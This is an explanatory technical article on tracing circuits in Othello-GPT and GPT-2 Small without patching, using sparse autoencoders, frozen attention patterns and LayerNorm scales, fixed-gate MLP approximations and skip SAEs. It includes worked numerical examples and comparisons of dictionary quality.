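# Patch-free circuit tracing with linear computation graphs in Othello-GPT and GPT-2

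## Background: features, circuits and the problems with patching

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's individual weights and activations produce its outputs. Most of this work now concerns the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. A common aim is to find circuits, which are sets of internal parts that together produce one behaviour, such as keeping track of an open bracket. To find a circuit, researchers have to know which parts influence which. They usually learn this by altering one part, running the model again and seeing what changes.

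In 2024 the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University proposed a way to trace circuits without altering the model's run, by computing each influence from the weights and the recorded activations. He, Ge and colleagues (2024) tested it on a small transformer trained on the board game Othello, in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) then applied it to GPT-2 Small, a language model from OpenAI, in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*.

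### The transformer as a running sum

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and moves in a board-game model. It turns each token into a vector, the embedding, and passes these vectors through alternating attention layers and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) emphasizes that each layer adds its output to what is already there. Each token position therefore has one running vector, the residual stream, which at any depth is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, a linear map called the unembedding converts this vector into logits, one score for each possible next token.

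Only attention layers move information between tokens. Each layer contains several heads, which work in parallel and add their outputs separately. Elhage and colleagues split the work of a head into two parts. The QK circuit (for query and key) determines which tokens the head attends to. For token $i$ and an earlier token $j$, it computes a score $x_i W_Q W_K^\top x_j^\top$, where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the two residual streams. A softmax turns the scores for token $i$ into positive weights that add up to one, called the attention pattern. The OV circuit (for output and value) determines what the head copies. It multiplies $x_j$ by the weight matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$, scales the result by the attention weight, and adds it to token $i$'s stream. The OV circuit is linear when the attention pattern is held fixed.

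An MLP works on one token at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, called neurons. It then applies a nonlinear function to each neuron and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original size. The nonlinear function is the main obstacle to tracing a contribution through the layer.

Each attention layer and each MLP is also preceded by a LayerNorm, which centres the vector and then divides it by its standard deviation. The division is the only nonlinear step. He and colleagues follow the common practice of treating the standard deviation recorded on the given input as a constant, which makes LayerNorm linear without changing its output for that input.

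### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. The superposition hypothesis explains this by supposing that a model represents more features than it has dimensions, each as a direction in the activation space. The directions can't all be at right angles, so they overlap, but this causes little interference as long as few features are active at once. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, which creates considerable pressure for superposition.

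A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a one-layer network for pulling such features apart. Ge and colleagues write it as

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D f, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1 .$$

Here $x$ is an activation from the model, such as the output of an attention layer on one token. The encoder $W_E$ has one row for each feature, and there are many more features than entries in $x$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each entry of $f$, the strength of one feature, is zero or positive. Column $i$ of the decoder $W_D$ is the direction $d_i$ of feature $i$, and the rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$ is the sum of these directions weighted by the features' strengths.

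The first term of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ penalises poor reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, sums the feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The L1 penalty also shrinks strengths that should be large, so Ge and colleagues afterwards tuned the decoder and a scale for each feature on the reconstruction term alone.

The reconstruction error, $\varepsilon = x - \hat{x}$, is the part of $x$ that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. The equation $x = \sum_i f_i d_i + \varepsilon$ therefore holds exactly for any dictionary, though a bad one has a large $\varepsilon$. Training uses no labels, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature represents, normally by looking at the inputs on which it is strongest.

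Features also permit finer circuits. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a circuit as a collection of model components responsible for a particular behaviour, typically with no claim that it is the smallest such collection. The components were mostly whole attention heads and MLPs in earlier work, but are features in the OpenMOSS papers, where the behaviour can be a logit or the activation of another feature in an intermediate layer.

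### Activation patching

In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, one looks for where a model processes the location of the Colosseum. One first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while replacing a single activation, such as the output of one MLP, with its saved value. If the logit for "Paris" goes up and the logit for "Rome" goes down, that MLP carries some information about the landmark. Repeating this for every MLP shows which ones carry such information.

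This method, called activation patching, is precise because of how the prompts are chosen. Both are in English and both are completed with a place, so patching does not identify components that handle only the language or the type of answer. Ablation, which replaces the activation with zero or its average over a dataset, lacks this control and disturbs everything the component does.

The direction of the patch also matters. Putting a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour, while putting a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the behaviour depends on the activation it replaced. If either of two components can produce the behaviour alone, corrupting one of them changes nothing, so a researcher who only corrupts components one at a time will miss both.

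The procedure for SAE features is the same on a smaller scale. One sets a single feature to zero and then recomputes either everything downstream, which He and colleagues call causal ablation, or only the module that contains the target feature, which they call direct ablation. They expect using the feature's average instead of zero to make little difference, since most features are off most of the time.

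### Three complaints about patching

He and colleagues had three reasons for wanting an alternative, and the evidence for them is of uneven strength.

A patched run can contain a mixture of activations that no ordinary input would produce, and later layers may respond to it in ways that have little to do with what they normally compute. He and colleagues support this point by citing Zhang and Nanda (2023). *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* compares corrupting a prompt by adding heavy random noise to the embeddings of key tokens with swapping those tokens for similar ones. On factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect of patching the MLPs was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped tokens. In GPT-2 Small, noise made an early attention head that detects repeated names appear to hurt performance on a task it helps with, and largely erased the head's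 normal attention pattern.

Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative, though, and they responded by swapping tokens and continuing to patch. So their results count against noisy corruption more than against patching itself. *reward-lens* (2026), a paper on a software library for studying reward models (networks that score another model's answers), summarises a 2025 study with broader implications for patching. In that study, a "non-trivial fraction" of large patching effects came from circuits that the model never uses on ordinary inputs.

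The second complaint is that models compensate for ablations. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured the importance of each layer in a 7-billion-parameter language model in two ways. The first was the layer's direct effect, which is how much its output, sent straight to the unembedding, adds to the logit of the model's top prediction. The second was how much ablating the layer lowers that logit. For most layers and prompts, ablation lowered the logit by less than the direct effect, even though it also removes whatever later layers would have built on the layer's output.

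Later layers turned out to be the reason. Ablating attention layer 18, for example, made attention layer 20 contribute more, which made up for part of the lost contribution. Late MLPs, which normally suppress the top prediction, suppressed it less. Dropout, the practice of randomly switching off parts of a network during training, did not cause these changes, since the model was trained without it.

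Wang and colleagues had already seen this in GPT-2 Small and called it backup behaviour. They studied indirect object identification, in which the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". When one of the heads that copy the name is ablated, a backup head starts to copy it instead, so ablation makes the original head look less important than it is. However, Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the repair is partial, at about 0.7 of the lost effect in the hydra experiments, so the remaining 0.3 is usually still visible.

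Researchers have not settled what causes self-repair. Earlier work attributed it partly to LayerNorm and partly to particular neurons. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) claims that components already oppose each other in the intact model. If this is right, some apparent repair should show up in an ordinary run as negative contributions, which a method that never edits the model could record.

Patching also takes a lot of compute because each patch needs its own run. This is manageable for a few dozen layers but much less so for features. Even in their small board-game model, He and colleagues counted about 1,000 active features in each residual stream. They call the growth in compute quadratic in their introduction, but their comparison table lists $n$ runs of the full model for $n$ candidate features and one target, which is linear. The quadratic figure presumably comes from counting every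 pair of features.

In the same table, direct ablation, which reruns only one module, takes the same order of compute as the patch-free method. The patch-free method therefore saves compute only relative to full reruns. He and colleagues recommend their method as an efficient alternative to ablating features, but do not claim that it is overwhelmingly superior.

### The gradient shortcut

There was already a cheaper substitute for patching. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, replaced the rerun with a linear estimate. If $a$ is the present value of an activation, $a'$ the value one would patch in, and $m$ the quantity of interest, such as a logit, then

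$$m(a') - m(a) \approx (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a} .$$

One backward pass, the same computation that training uses, gives this derivative for every activation in the model. Syed, Rager and Conmy used this in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* to score every edge of a model's computation graph with two forward passes and one backward pass. When the replacement value is zero, the estimate is minus the activation times its gradient. Hierarchical attribution, the pruning algorithm in the second OpenMOSS paper, starts from the same product.

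Attribution patching is less accurate than real patching because a derivative gives the slope at one point, while a patch may move the activation a long way. Where a softmax has saturated, for instance, the slope is close to zero even if a full swap would change the output a lot. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two classes of failure in which attribution patching overlooks components that matter. They modified the method to reduce both, and they recommend using it as a filter to select candidates for real patching.

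### Reading off the terms

If the target is a sum, there is nothing to estimate: one can read off the terms. Take the simplest case, a dictionary that reads the residual stream directly, and a feature in it with encoder row $w$ and bias $b$. The stream $x$ is a sum of upstream features $f_i d_i$, their dictionaries' reconstruction errors $\varepsilon$ and a vector $p$ that marks the token's position, so with LayerNorm's scale held fixed and folded into $w$, the feature's activation before ReLU is

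$$w \cdot x + b = \sum_i f_i \,(w \cdot d_i) + w \cdot \varepsilon + w \cdot p + b .$$

Each term $f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$ is the direct contribution of one upstream feature. If three features contribute 4, 1 and −2 and everything else is negligible, the target's activation is 3, mainly because of the first. These contributions are computed from an ordinary run with nothing removed, so later layers have no removal to compensate for. They explain how the activation arose on this input, but not what the model would have done without a given feature, which is what patching measures. A head can supply most of a logit and still be dispensable if another component would compensate for its removal. The decomposition also requires everything between the two features to be linear, or any nonlinear part to be held fixed.

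### The two papers

Zhengfu He, Xuyang Ge, Qiong Tang, Tianxiang Sun, Qinyuan Cheng and Xipeng Qiu released the first paper in February 2024. It is about Othello-GPT, a transformer that learns to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from move sequences alone. They trained their own version with 6 layers, a 128-dimensional residual stream and about 1.2 million parameters, and left out dropout because it encourages redundancy.

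He and colleagues used ordinary SAEs, with 1,024 features each, on the output of every attention layer and every MLP. An ordinary SAE on an MLP's output reconstructs that output without representing how the MLP computed it, so they needed an approximation to trace the MLP's features back to its input. They acknowledge that the dictionaries were also far from ideal. About 75% of the units in each were dead, and in the late MLPs the number of features active at once was close to 128, the width of the residual stream, so the activations were hardly sparse.

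The second paper, by Xuyang Ge, Fukang Zhu, Wentao Shu, Junxuan Wang, Zhengfu He and Xipeng Qiu, appeared in May 2024, and they presented it at a workshop of that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. It studies GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers and a 768-dimensional residual stream. They trained ordinary SAEs on the 12 attention outputs and at 24 points along the residual stream. For each of the 12 MLPs they trained a skip SAE, soon renamed a transcoder, which reads the MLP's input and predicts its output. Each dictionary started with 24,576 features, and the attention and MLP dictionaries had an average of between 20 and 127 features active per token. The first paper did not use skip SAEs, and all the Othello-GPT results rely on ordinary dictionaries and the approximation.

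## Where the dictionaries go, and how features are traced through attention outputs

One can split a feature's activation into upstream contributions only if the upstream dictionaries together cover everything in the residual stream, so the first decision is where to train them. He and colleagues compare five places: the word embedding, the residual stream between layers, the hidden layer of each MLP, the output of each attention layer and the output of each MLP. Earlier work had concentrated on the first three. He and colleagues recommend the word embedding and the attention and MLP outputs.

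### Five places to train a dictionary

A dictionary on the word embedding covers only the information each token contributes before any computation. He et al. call it a good starting point, but it can't explain the rest of the model.

The residual stream is the intuitive place to train dictionaries because its features describe everything the model has computed up to a given depth, but these features are hard to compare between depths. A single dictionary for the whole stream must represent activations whose distribution shifts from layer to layer, which He and colleagues expect to harm its features. Separate dictionaries for each layer avoid this problem, but the same concept can then have a different direction in each dictionary. Subtracting the features before a layer from the features after it therefore doesn't give what the layer added, unless one first matches the features across the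 two dictionaries.

Placing a dictionary on the MLP's hidden layer has two drawbacks. The hidden layer is wider than the stream, so He and colleagues estimate that the dictionary needs 4 to 16 times as many parameters. They square the ratio of the two widths, which assumes that the number of features grows in proportion to the width. The matrix that maps the hidden layer back to the stream also reduces the number of dimensions, so it maps some directions to zero. A dictionary may contain features along those directions, which would have no effect downstream.

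The outputs of attention layers and MLPs avoid these problems because they are exactly what the model adds to the stream, so understanding each output is enough to understand their sum. The drawback is a much longer list of features. For GPT-2 Small, Ge and colleagues report that their residual-stream dictionary just before attention layer 10 (counting from 0) has an average of about 115 active features per token, while the attention and MLP dictionaries of the ten layers below average about 1,560 in total. However, the longer list also shows which layer wrote each part of the stream, which tracing requires.

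In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) made nearly the same choice for attention, but trained their dictionaries on the heads' concatenated outputs before the output matrix $W_O$. Since $W_O$ is linear, they expect to find the same features on either side of it. Before $W_O$, each head has its own section of the vector, whereas afterward all heads write to the same 768 numbers. The length of a feature's direction within a head's section therefore gives a rough measure, computable from the weights alone, of how strongly that head writes the feature. They decided against a separate dictionary for each head because several heads may produce a feature jointly.

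### The stream as a sum of features

With a dictionary on everything that writes to the stream, the stream at one token is

$$x = \sum_{S} \Bigl( \sum_i f_i^S d_i^S + \varepsilon^S \Bigr) + p .$$

Here $S$ runs over the upstream dictionaries, and the strengths $f$, directions $d$, errors $\varepsilon$ and position embedding $p$ are as before. He and colleagues leave out the errors, which makes the equation approximate. This has little effect in Othello-GPT, where their dictionaries reconstruct almost perfectly. Ge and colleagues keep the errors in the equation but drop them when they isolate a circuit.

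To keep the circuits simple, Ge and colleagues trained their dictionaries without a decoder bias, a constant vector that many SAEs add to every reconstruction. The Othello-GPT dictionaries do have decoder biases, which can appear in a trace as contributors to the sum that no input feature explains. Ge and colleagues also refer to features of a word-embedding dictionary, but they don't list one among the dictionaries they trained. The nearest is the residual-stream dictionary before the first attention layer, where the stream is the word embedding plus $p$.

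### Tracing a feature through an attention layer

Suppose the target feature is in the dictionary on an attention layer's output at token $i$, and has encoder row $w$ and bias $b$. The aim is to write its activation as a sum over features active below the layer, at token $i$ and all earlier tokens.

The first step is to fix the attention pattern, which makes the OV circuit linear. If $A^h_{ij}$ is the attention that head $h$ pays from token $i$ to token $j$ in the recorded run, the layer's output is

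$$\mathrm{out}_i = \sum_h \sum_j A^h_{ij} \, W_O^h W_V^h \, \frac{x_j}{\sigma_j} + \text{constants} .$$

The number $\sigma_j$ is LayerNorm's standard deviation at token $j$, also fixed at its recorded value. The rest of LayerNorm is part of $W_V^h$ and the constants.

Next, one replaces each $x_j$ by its sum of features. The matrix $W_O^h W_V^h$ then acts on every feature direction separately and turns $d_k$ into the vector that head $h$ would write if it copied that feature alone. Finally, one takes the dot product with $w$. The contribution of feature $k$ at token $j$ through head $h$ is

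$$c(h, j, k) = \frac{A^h_{ij}}{\sigma_j} \; f_{k,j} \; \bigl( w^\top W_O^h W_V^h d_k \bigr) .$$

The target's activation before ReLU is the sum of all the $c(h,j,k)$, the corresponding terms for the errors and position embeddings, and the constants, including $b$.

Only the attention weight, the standard deviation and the feature's strength depend on the input. The bracket contains only weights, so one can compute the row $w^\top W_O^h W_V^h$ once for each head and reuse it for every feature, token and prompt. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) derives the same kind of vector for targets in a later layer's transcoder, also with the attention scores fixed. It treats the vector as a feature and compares it with the model's token embeddings to find which words would activate the target most through that head.

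Each contribution is labeled by head, source token and feature, so one can total the contributions by any of the three. Summing over tokens and features, for example, gives each head's share. For a target in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small and a prompt of 20 tokens, 12 heads and some 1,560 features per token make about 374,000 terms, so in practice one looks at the totals first and then at the individual terms behind the large ones.

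Kissane and colleagues apply this method to the prompt "Amanda Heyman, professional photographer. She". They start with a layer 3 attention feature that is active on "She" and split its activation by source token, which leads back to "anda", the second piece of "Amanda". They then split that token's residual stream by feature and find one feature for names that end in "anda" and another for "Amanda" itself. Using the same procedure on the prompt "So Dave is a really good friend isn't", they find that information about Dave first moves to the token "is" and then to the end of the sentence.

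Kissane and colleagues use residual-stream dictionaries to label the stream at each source token, then break the stream down by upstream layer. So a trace can use residual-stream features, as long as it doesn't subtract one dictionary's features from another's. Kissane and colleagues trace only between attention layers because they had no linear way to trace through the MLPs.

### A two-dimensional example

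This example uses a stream with two dimensions, a prompt of two tokens and an attention layer with two heads, A and B. The upstream features $u$ and $v$ have directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. At token 1, $u$ has strength 4 and $v$ has strength 2, so the stream is $(4, 2)$. At token 2, only $v$ is active, with strength 4, so the stream is $(0, 4)$. The example leaves out LayerNorm, the errors and the position embedding to keep the arithmetic short.

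The target feature is at token 2, with $w = (2, 1)$ and $b = -1.5$. From there, head A pays 0.75 of its attention to token 1 and 0.25 to token 2, and head B pays 0.5 to each. Their OV matrices are

$$W_O^A W_V^A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_O^B W_V^B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} .$$

Multiplying $w^\top$ by these gives $(2, -1)$ for head A and $(0, 2)$ for head B. Through head A, then, each unit of $u$ raises the target by 2 and each unit of $v$ lowers it by 1, before attention. Through head B, $u$ has no effect and each unit of $v$ raises the target by 2. The contribution of $u$ at token 1 through head A is $0.75 \times 4 \times 2 = 6$, and the other terms follow in the same way:

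| Source | Through head A | Through head B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ at token 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| $v$ at token 1 | −1.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| $v$ at token 2 | −1 | 4 | 3 |
| All sources | 3.5 | 6 | 9.5 |

Running the layer directly gives the same answer. Head A writes $(3, -2.5)$ and head B writes $(3, 0)$. Their sum is $(6, -2.5)$, and its dot product with $(2, 1)$ is 9.5. The bias lowers this to an activation of 8, and $u$ at token 1 contributes 6 of that, or 75%. A share like this can exceed 100% when other terms are negative.

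In the last column, $v$ at token 1 looks negligible only because the two heads' contributions nearly cancel. Summing over heads before deciding what to keep would miss both effects.

The table also takes the attention weights as given. If removing $v$ from token 1 changed where head A attends, the target could move by much more than 0.5. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that one can fix $W(x)$ in any function of the form $W(x)\,x + b$ and read off contributions, but that the result is trivial unless one also explains how $W(x)$ came about or shows that it hardly varies. For attention, they explain the scores in a separate step.

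### What freezing LayerNorm assumes

LayerNorm has the same form, but He and colleagues add no second step for it. The full operation is

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta ,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of $x$, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors. Subtracting the mean, multiplying by $\gamma$ and adding $\beta$ all fold into the neighbouring weights. Dividing by $\sigma$ doesn't, because every feature in the stream helps to determine $\sigma$.

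Freezing $\sigma$ at its recorded value ignores how a feature affects all the others by changing the scale. Suppose the centred stream has two uncorrelated parts with standard deviations 3 and 4. Then $\sigma$ is 5, and LayerNorm shrinks the second part's standard deviation from 4 to 0.8. Without the first part, $\sigma$ would be 4 and the second part would come out at 1. A target that reads only the second part would therefore be a quarter larger, even though the first part contributes nothing to it when $\sigma$ is frozen.

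Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the size of this effect for GPT-2 Small's attention heads. They computed each head's contribution to the logit of the correct next token with the final LayerNorm frozen, then compared it with the actual change in the logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final stream and recomputed LayerNorm. Over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the two differed on average by 49% of the size of the actual change (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). The difference vanished in a version of the model that they had fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm.

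That is a large error, but it concerns whole heads and the last LayerNorm, so the figure doesn't carry over directly to features inside the model. The relative error need not be smaller for a single feature, because the feature's effect on $\sigma$ and its own contribution shrink together. The result does undercut the expectation of He and colleagues that their attention traces should match direct ablation in theory, since they match only if the ablation also keeps the standard deviation and the attention pattern at their recorded values. The trace is still an exact account of how the recorded activation adds up.

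A model without LayerNorm would remove the assumption and perform almost as well. On held-out web text, the LayerNorm-free GPT-2 Small has a loss of 3.08, compared with 3.10 for the original and 3.01 for a copy with the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning. Its internals are similar to the original's but not identical, so its circuits might differ. Baroni and colleagues also found that attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of patching, was no more accurate in this model than in the original, so the method's errors must come mostly from other nonlinearities.

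### Training the GPT-2 dictionaries

Ge and colleagues trained each of their 48 GPT-2 dictionaries on 1 billion tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They used only the first 256 tokens of each text and discarded shorter texts. Each dictionary has 24,576 features, 32 times the width of the residual stream, and took about 20 hours to train on an NVIDIA A100 GPU, or roughly 960 GPU-hours for all 48.

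They also rescaled the activations to a length of $\sqrt{768}$ before training. Their wording suggests that each token has its own scaling factor. If so, a trace has to hold this factor fixed, as it does LayerNorm's standard deviation.

After training, Ge and colleagues pruned each dictionary by three criteria. The first removes features whose decoder direction is shorter than 0.99. The L1 penalty favors small strengths, and therefore long directions. Training caps the length at 1, so a useful feature should reach the cap. The second removes features whose strength never reaches 1, which contribute little and, in their experience, activate in unrelated situations. The third removes features active on fewer than one token in a million. These mostly respond to a particular token in a particular context, and Ge and colleagues consider them too trivial to help explain how features combine. Whatever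 the pruned features had reconstructed becomes part of the error, unless the remaining features can reconstruct it.

The last stage is tuning to correct the L1 penalty's shrinkage of feature strengths. Ge and colleagues cite Wright and Sharkey's derivation that a feature with true strength $g$ shrinks to $g - cd/2$, where $c$ is the penalty coefficient and $d$ is the dimension. Keeping the encoder fixed during tuning preserved the dictionary's sparsity.

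The resulting attention dictionaries explain between 69% and 92% of the variance in the outputs they reconstruct, with 23 to 127 features active per token. The table below also gives the share of the loss they recover, which measures how well the model predicts the next token when the reconstruction replaces the layer's output. A score of 100% means the model predicts as well as it does intact, and 0% means it predicts no better than with the layer ablated. The last two columns give the same measures for the dictionaries of Kissane and colleagues.

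| Layer | Variance explained, Ge and colleagues | Active features, Ge and colleagues | Loss recovered, Ge and colleagues | Active features, Kissane and colleagues | Loss recovered, Kissane and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 30 | 99% | 3 | 99% |
| 1 | 82% | 66 | 97% | 20 | 78% |
| 2 | 83% | 70 | 94% | 16 | 90% |
| 3 | 69% | 54 | 87% | 15 | 84% |
| 4 | 75% | 87 | 90% | 15 | 88% |
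| 5 | 82% | 127 | 98% | 20 | 85% |
| 6 | 77% | 101 | 94% | 19 | 82% |
| 7 | 79% | 103 | 91% | 19 | 83% |
| 8 | 80% | 122 | 89% | 20 | 76% |
| 9 | 82% | 108 | 90% | 21 | 83% |
| 10 | 84% | 100 | 88% | 16 | 85% |
| 11 | 85% | 23 | 85% | 8 | 89% |

The OpenMOSS dictionaries use roughly three to ten times as many features per token. This improves reconstruction a lot in layers 1 and 5 but by only two or three percentage points in layers 3, 4 and 10, and in layer 11 the sparser dictionary recovers more of the loss. The extra features make every trace longer, and they help only if a person can tell what they represent. Kissane and colleagues inspected 30 randomly chosen features in each layer of their own dictionaries and judged about 80% of them interpretable.

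## Tracing features through the MLP: a fixed-gate approximation, then skip SAEs

An attention layer becomes linear once its attention pattern is fixed, but an MLP applies a nonlinear function to each neuron. For Othello-GPT, He and colleagues fixed part of that function too. For GPT-2 Small, Ge and colleagues replaced the whole MLP with a sparse dictionary that they could trace exactly. This moved the approximation from the tracing to the dictionary, which only imitates the MLP.

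### Holding the gates fixed

Most common activation functions have the form $h \cdot \sigma(h)$, where $h$ is the neuron's input and $\sigma(h)$ acts as a gate. For ReLU, the gate is 1 when $h$ is positive and 0 otherwise. For GELU, which GPT-2 uses, the gate rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as $h$ increases. He et al. record each gate's value on the given input and treat it as a constant. Each neuron's output is then a constant times $h$, which is linear in the residual stream.

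Suppose the target is a feature in an ordinary SAE on the MLP's output, with encoder row $w$. Let $W_{in}$ be the matrix that maps the stream $x$ to the neurons and $W_{out}$ the one that maps them back, with LayerNorm's scale fixed as before. An upstream feature with strength $f_k$ and direction $d_k$ then has the Approximate Direct Contribution

$$\mathrm{ADC}_k = w^\top W_{out} \bigl( \sigma(W_{in}\, x) \odot W_{in}\, f_k d_k \bigr) .$$

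The feature adds $W_{in} f_k d_k$ to the neurons' inputs. The operation $\odot$ multiplies each neuron's entry by its recorded gate, and $w^\top W_{out}$ converts the results into an effect on the target. Since this effect is a sum over neurons, its terms also show which neurons carry the contribution.

The contributions, plus the matching terms for the reconstruction errors, the position embedding and the biases, sum exactly to the target's activation before ReLU. The formula is still an approximation because a feature also helps to open or close the gates, and its term omits that effect.

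For a ReLU network, the result is the same as multiplying the feature's strength by the gradient of the target, so the method is attribution patching across a single layer with a replacement value of zero. For GELU, the fixed gate and the gradient give different results. A neuron with input 0.5 has a gate of 0.69 and an output of 0.35, but GELU's slope there is 0.87, so credits based on the gradient would sum to 0.43, while credits based on the fixed gate sum to the correct 0.35.

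For example, a ReLU neuron might feed the target with a weight of 1, while one upstream feature adds 3 to the neuron's input and another subtracts 1. The input is then 2, so the gate is open and the output is 2. The method assigns the features credits of 3 and −1. Removing the first feature would make the input −1 and the output 0, so its ablation effect is only 2. The remaining 1 of its credit offset the second feature's −1, which no longer affects the output once the gate closes. Removing only the second feature would raise the output to 3, so its ablation effect is −1, the same as its credit. The ablation effects sum to 1, while the credits sum to 2, the actual output.

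### Neurons that are switched off

If the second feature subtracts 4 instead of 1, the neuron's input is −1, its gate is closed, and both features get zero credit. Removing the second feature would raise the output to 3, so ablation detects that it was suppressing the neuron, but the fixed-gate approximation misses this.

A feature can raise a target by activating neurons that raise it or by shutting off neurons that lower it. He et al. acknowledge that their formula captures the first effect but misses the second when a neuron is fully off, because the closed gate multiplies every contribution through that neuron by zero.

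They argue that this usually can't hide the main cause of a strong activation. Shutting off neurons that suppress the target only removes their negative effect, so on its own it can't raise the target above the level set by the biases. Anything above that has to come through open neurons. In their experience, most MLP features decompose in an interpretable way and the biases contribute little, though they don't say how many features they examined.

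One exception is feature 319 in the dictionary for layer 4's MLP. For this feature the method names the decoder biases of two earlier dictionaries as the main contributors. He and colleagues suspect an OR gate, such as a neuron that computes

$$c = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b) .$$

If $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, then $c$ is 1 when at least one of them is 1. When both are 1, the neuron's input is −1, so its gate is closed and all of $c$ appears to come from the constant 1, with no contribution from $a$ or $b$.

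Ablation also fails here, as it does whenever either of two components is enough on its own. If only one of $a$ and $b$ is removed, the neuron's input is 0 and $c$ is still 1. He and colleagues conclude that neither their method nor patching can identify both inputs of an OR gate. However, adding $a$ to a run in which both inputs are off does raise $c$ from 0 to 1.

The fixed gate also fails in cases where ablating a single feature works. If $a$ is 1.5 and $b$ is 0, the neuron's input is −0.5 and $a$ still gets no credit, even though removing $a$ lowers $c$ from 1 to 0. So the problem affects any feature that acts by switching a neuron off, whether or not a second feature would also have switched it off.

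### The check against patching

To see how often this matters, He and colleagues compared their method with direct ablation, which removes one upstream feature at a time and reruns only the MLP. They sampled 10 games and took the three most active features in each of the six MLP dictionaries, for 180 targets. For each target, they listed the five most important upstream features with each method, then divided the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. This ratio averaged 0.68.

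Two lists of five features score 0.67 if they share four and 0.43 if they share three, so the methods typically agreed on about four of the top five. That is far more than expected by chance, since a residual stream can have about 1,000 active features.

The test is still fairly easy because it uses the three most active features in each layer. He and colleagues argue that a strongly active feature must get much of its activation through open neurons, which is the part the formula captures, so this choice favours the method. The score also compares only which features are on the lists, so two methods could match perfectly and still give contributions of different sizes or even opposite signs. Four out of five is good enough for finding candidates to inspect, which is how He and colleagues use the method when they trace how an early MLP recognises a flipped piece.

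### Contributions that change with the input

Another drawback of a fixed-gate trace is that a feature's coefficient changes with the gates, which no comparison on individual inputs would reveal. The feature's contribution is its strength times this coefficient, which is $w^\top W_{out}$ applied to the gated $W_{in} d_k$. In the one-neuron example, the first feature adds 3 to the neuron's input both times, but it contributes 3 to the target when the other feature subtracts 1 and 0 when the other feature subtracts 4. Othello-GPT has 512 neurons in each MLP, and each can be open on one move and closed on the next.

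*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, by Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda, illustrates why this is unsatisfying. Suppose that patching on one input shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates a certain feature after the MLP. This doesn't show whether a feature for English surnames would also activate it, or whether there are inputs where the Polish surname feature is active and the later feature isn't. Averaging over many inputs shows a general tendency but doesn't explain any particular case.

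The attention coefficients also depend on the input, but one can explain the attention scores in a separate step. He and colleagues have no such step for the gates, and it is hard to see how one would work, because it would have to explain hundreds of neurons, most of which mean nothing on their own.

### Replacing the MLP

Ge and colleagues' solution was to train a dictionary that reads the MLP's input and predicts its output. They first called it a skip SAE:

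$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{y} = W_D f, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1 .$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream just before the MLP and $y$ is what the MLP adds to it. The only change from an ordinary SAE is that the reconstruction target is $y$ instead of $x$.

A skip SAE applies its encoder to the MLP's input $x$, whereas an ordinary SAE on the MLP's output encodes that output. Because $x$ is already a sum of upstream features, each one contributes $f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$ to a skip SAE feature with encoder row $w$, apart from the scaling of the input. This is the same product as for a dictionary that reads the residual stream directly, and calculating it doesn't involve the MLP's neurons.

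A skip SAE can also represent the OR gate in a more traceable form. If $a$ and $b$ are never negative, then

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b) - \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1) .$$

When both inputs are on, both units on the right are active, and each gives equal credit to $a$ and $b$. The form on the left needs a constant 1 in the output. Ge and colleagues' skip SAEs have no decoder bias, so they can supply that constant only with a feature that is always on. They didn't test their dictionaries on such cases, so their results don't show whether training finds the form on the right.

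### Why the ReLU is acceptable here

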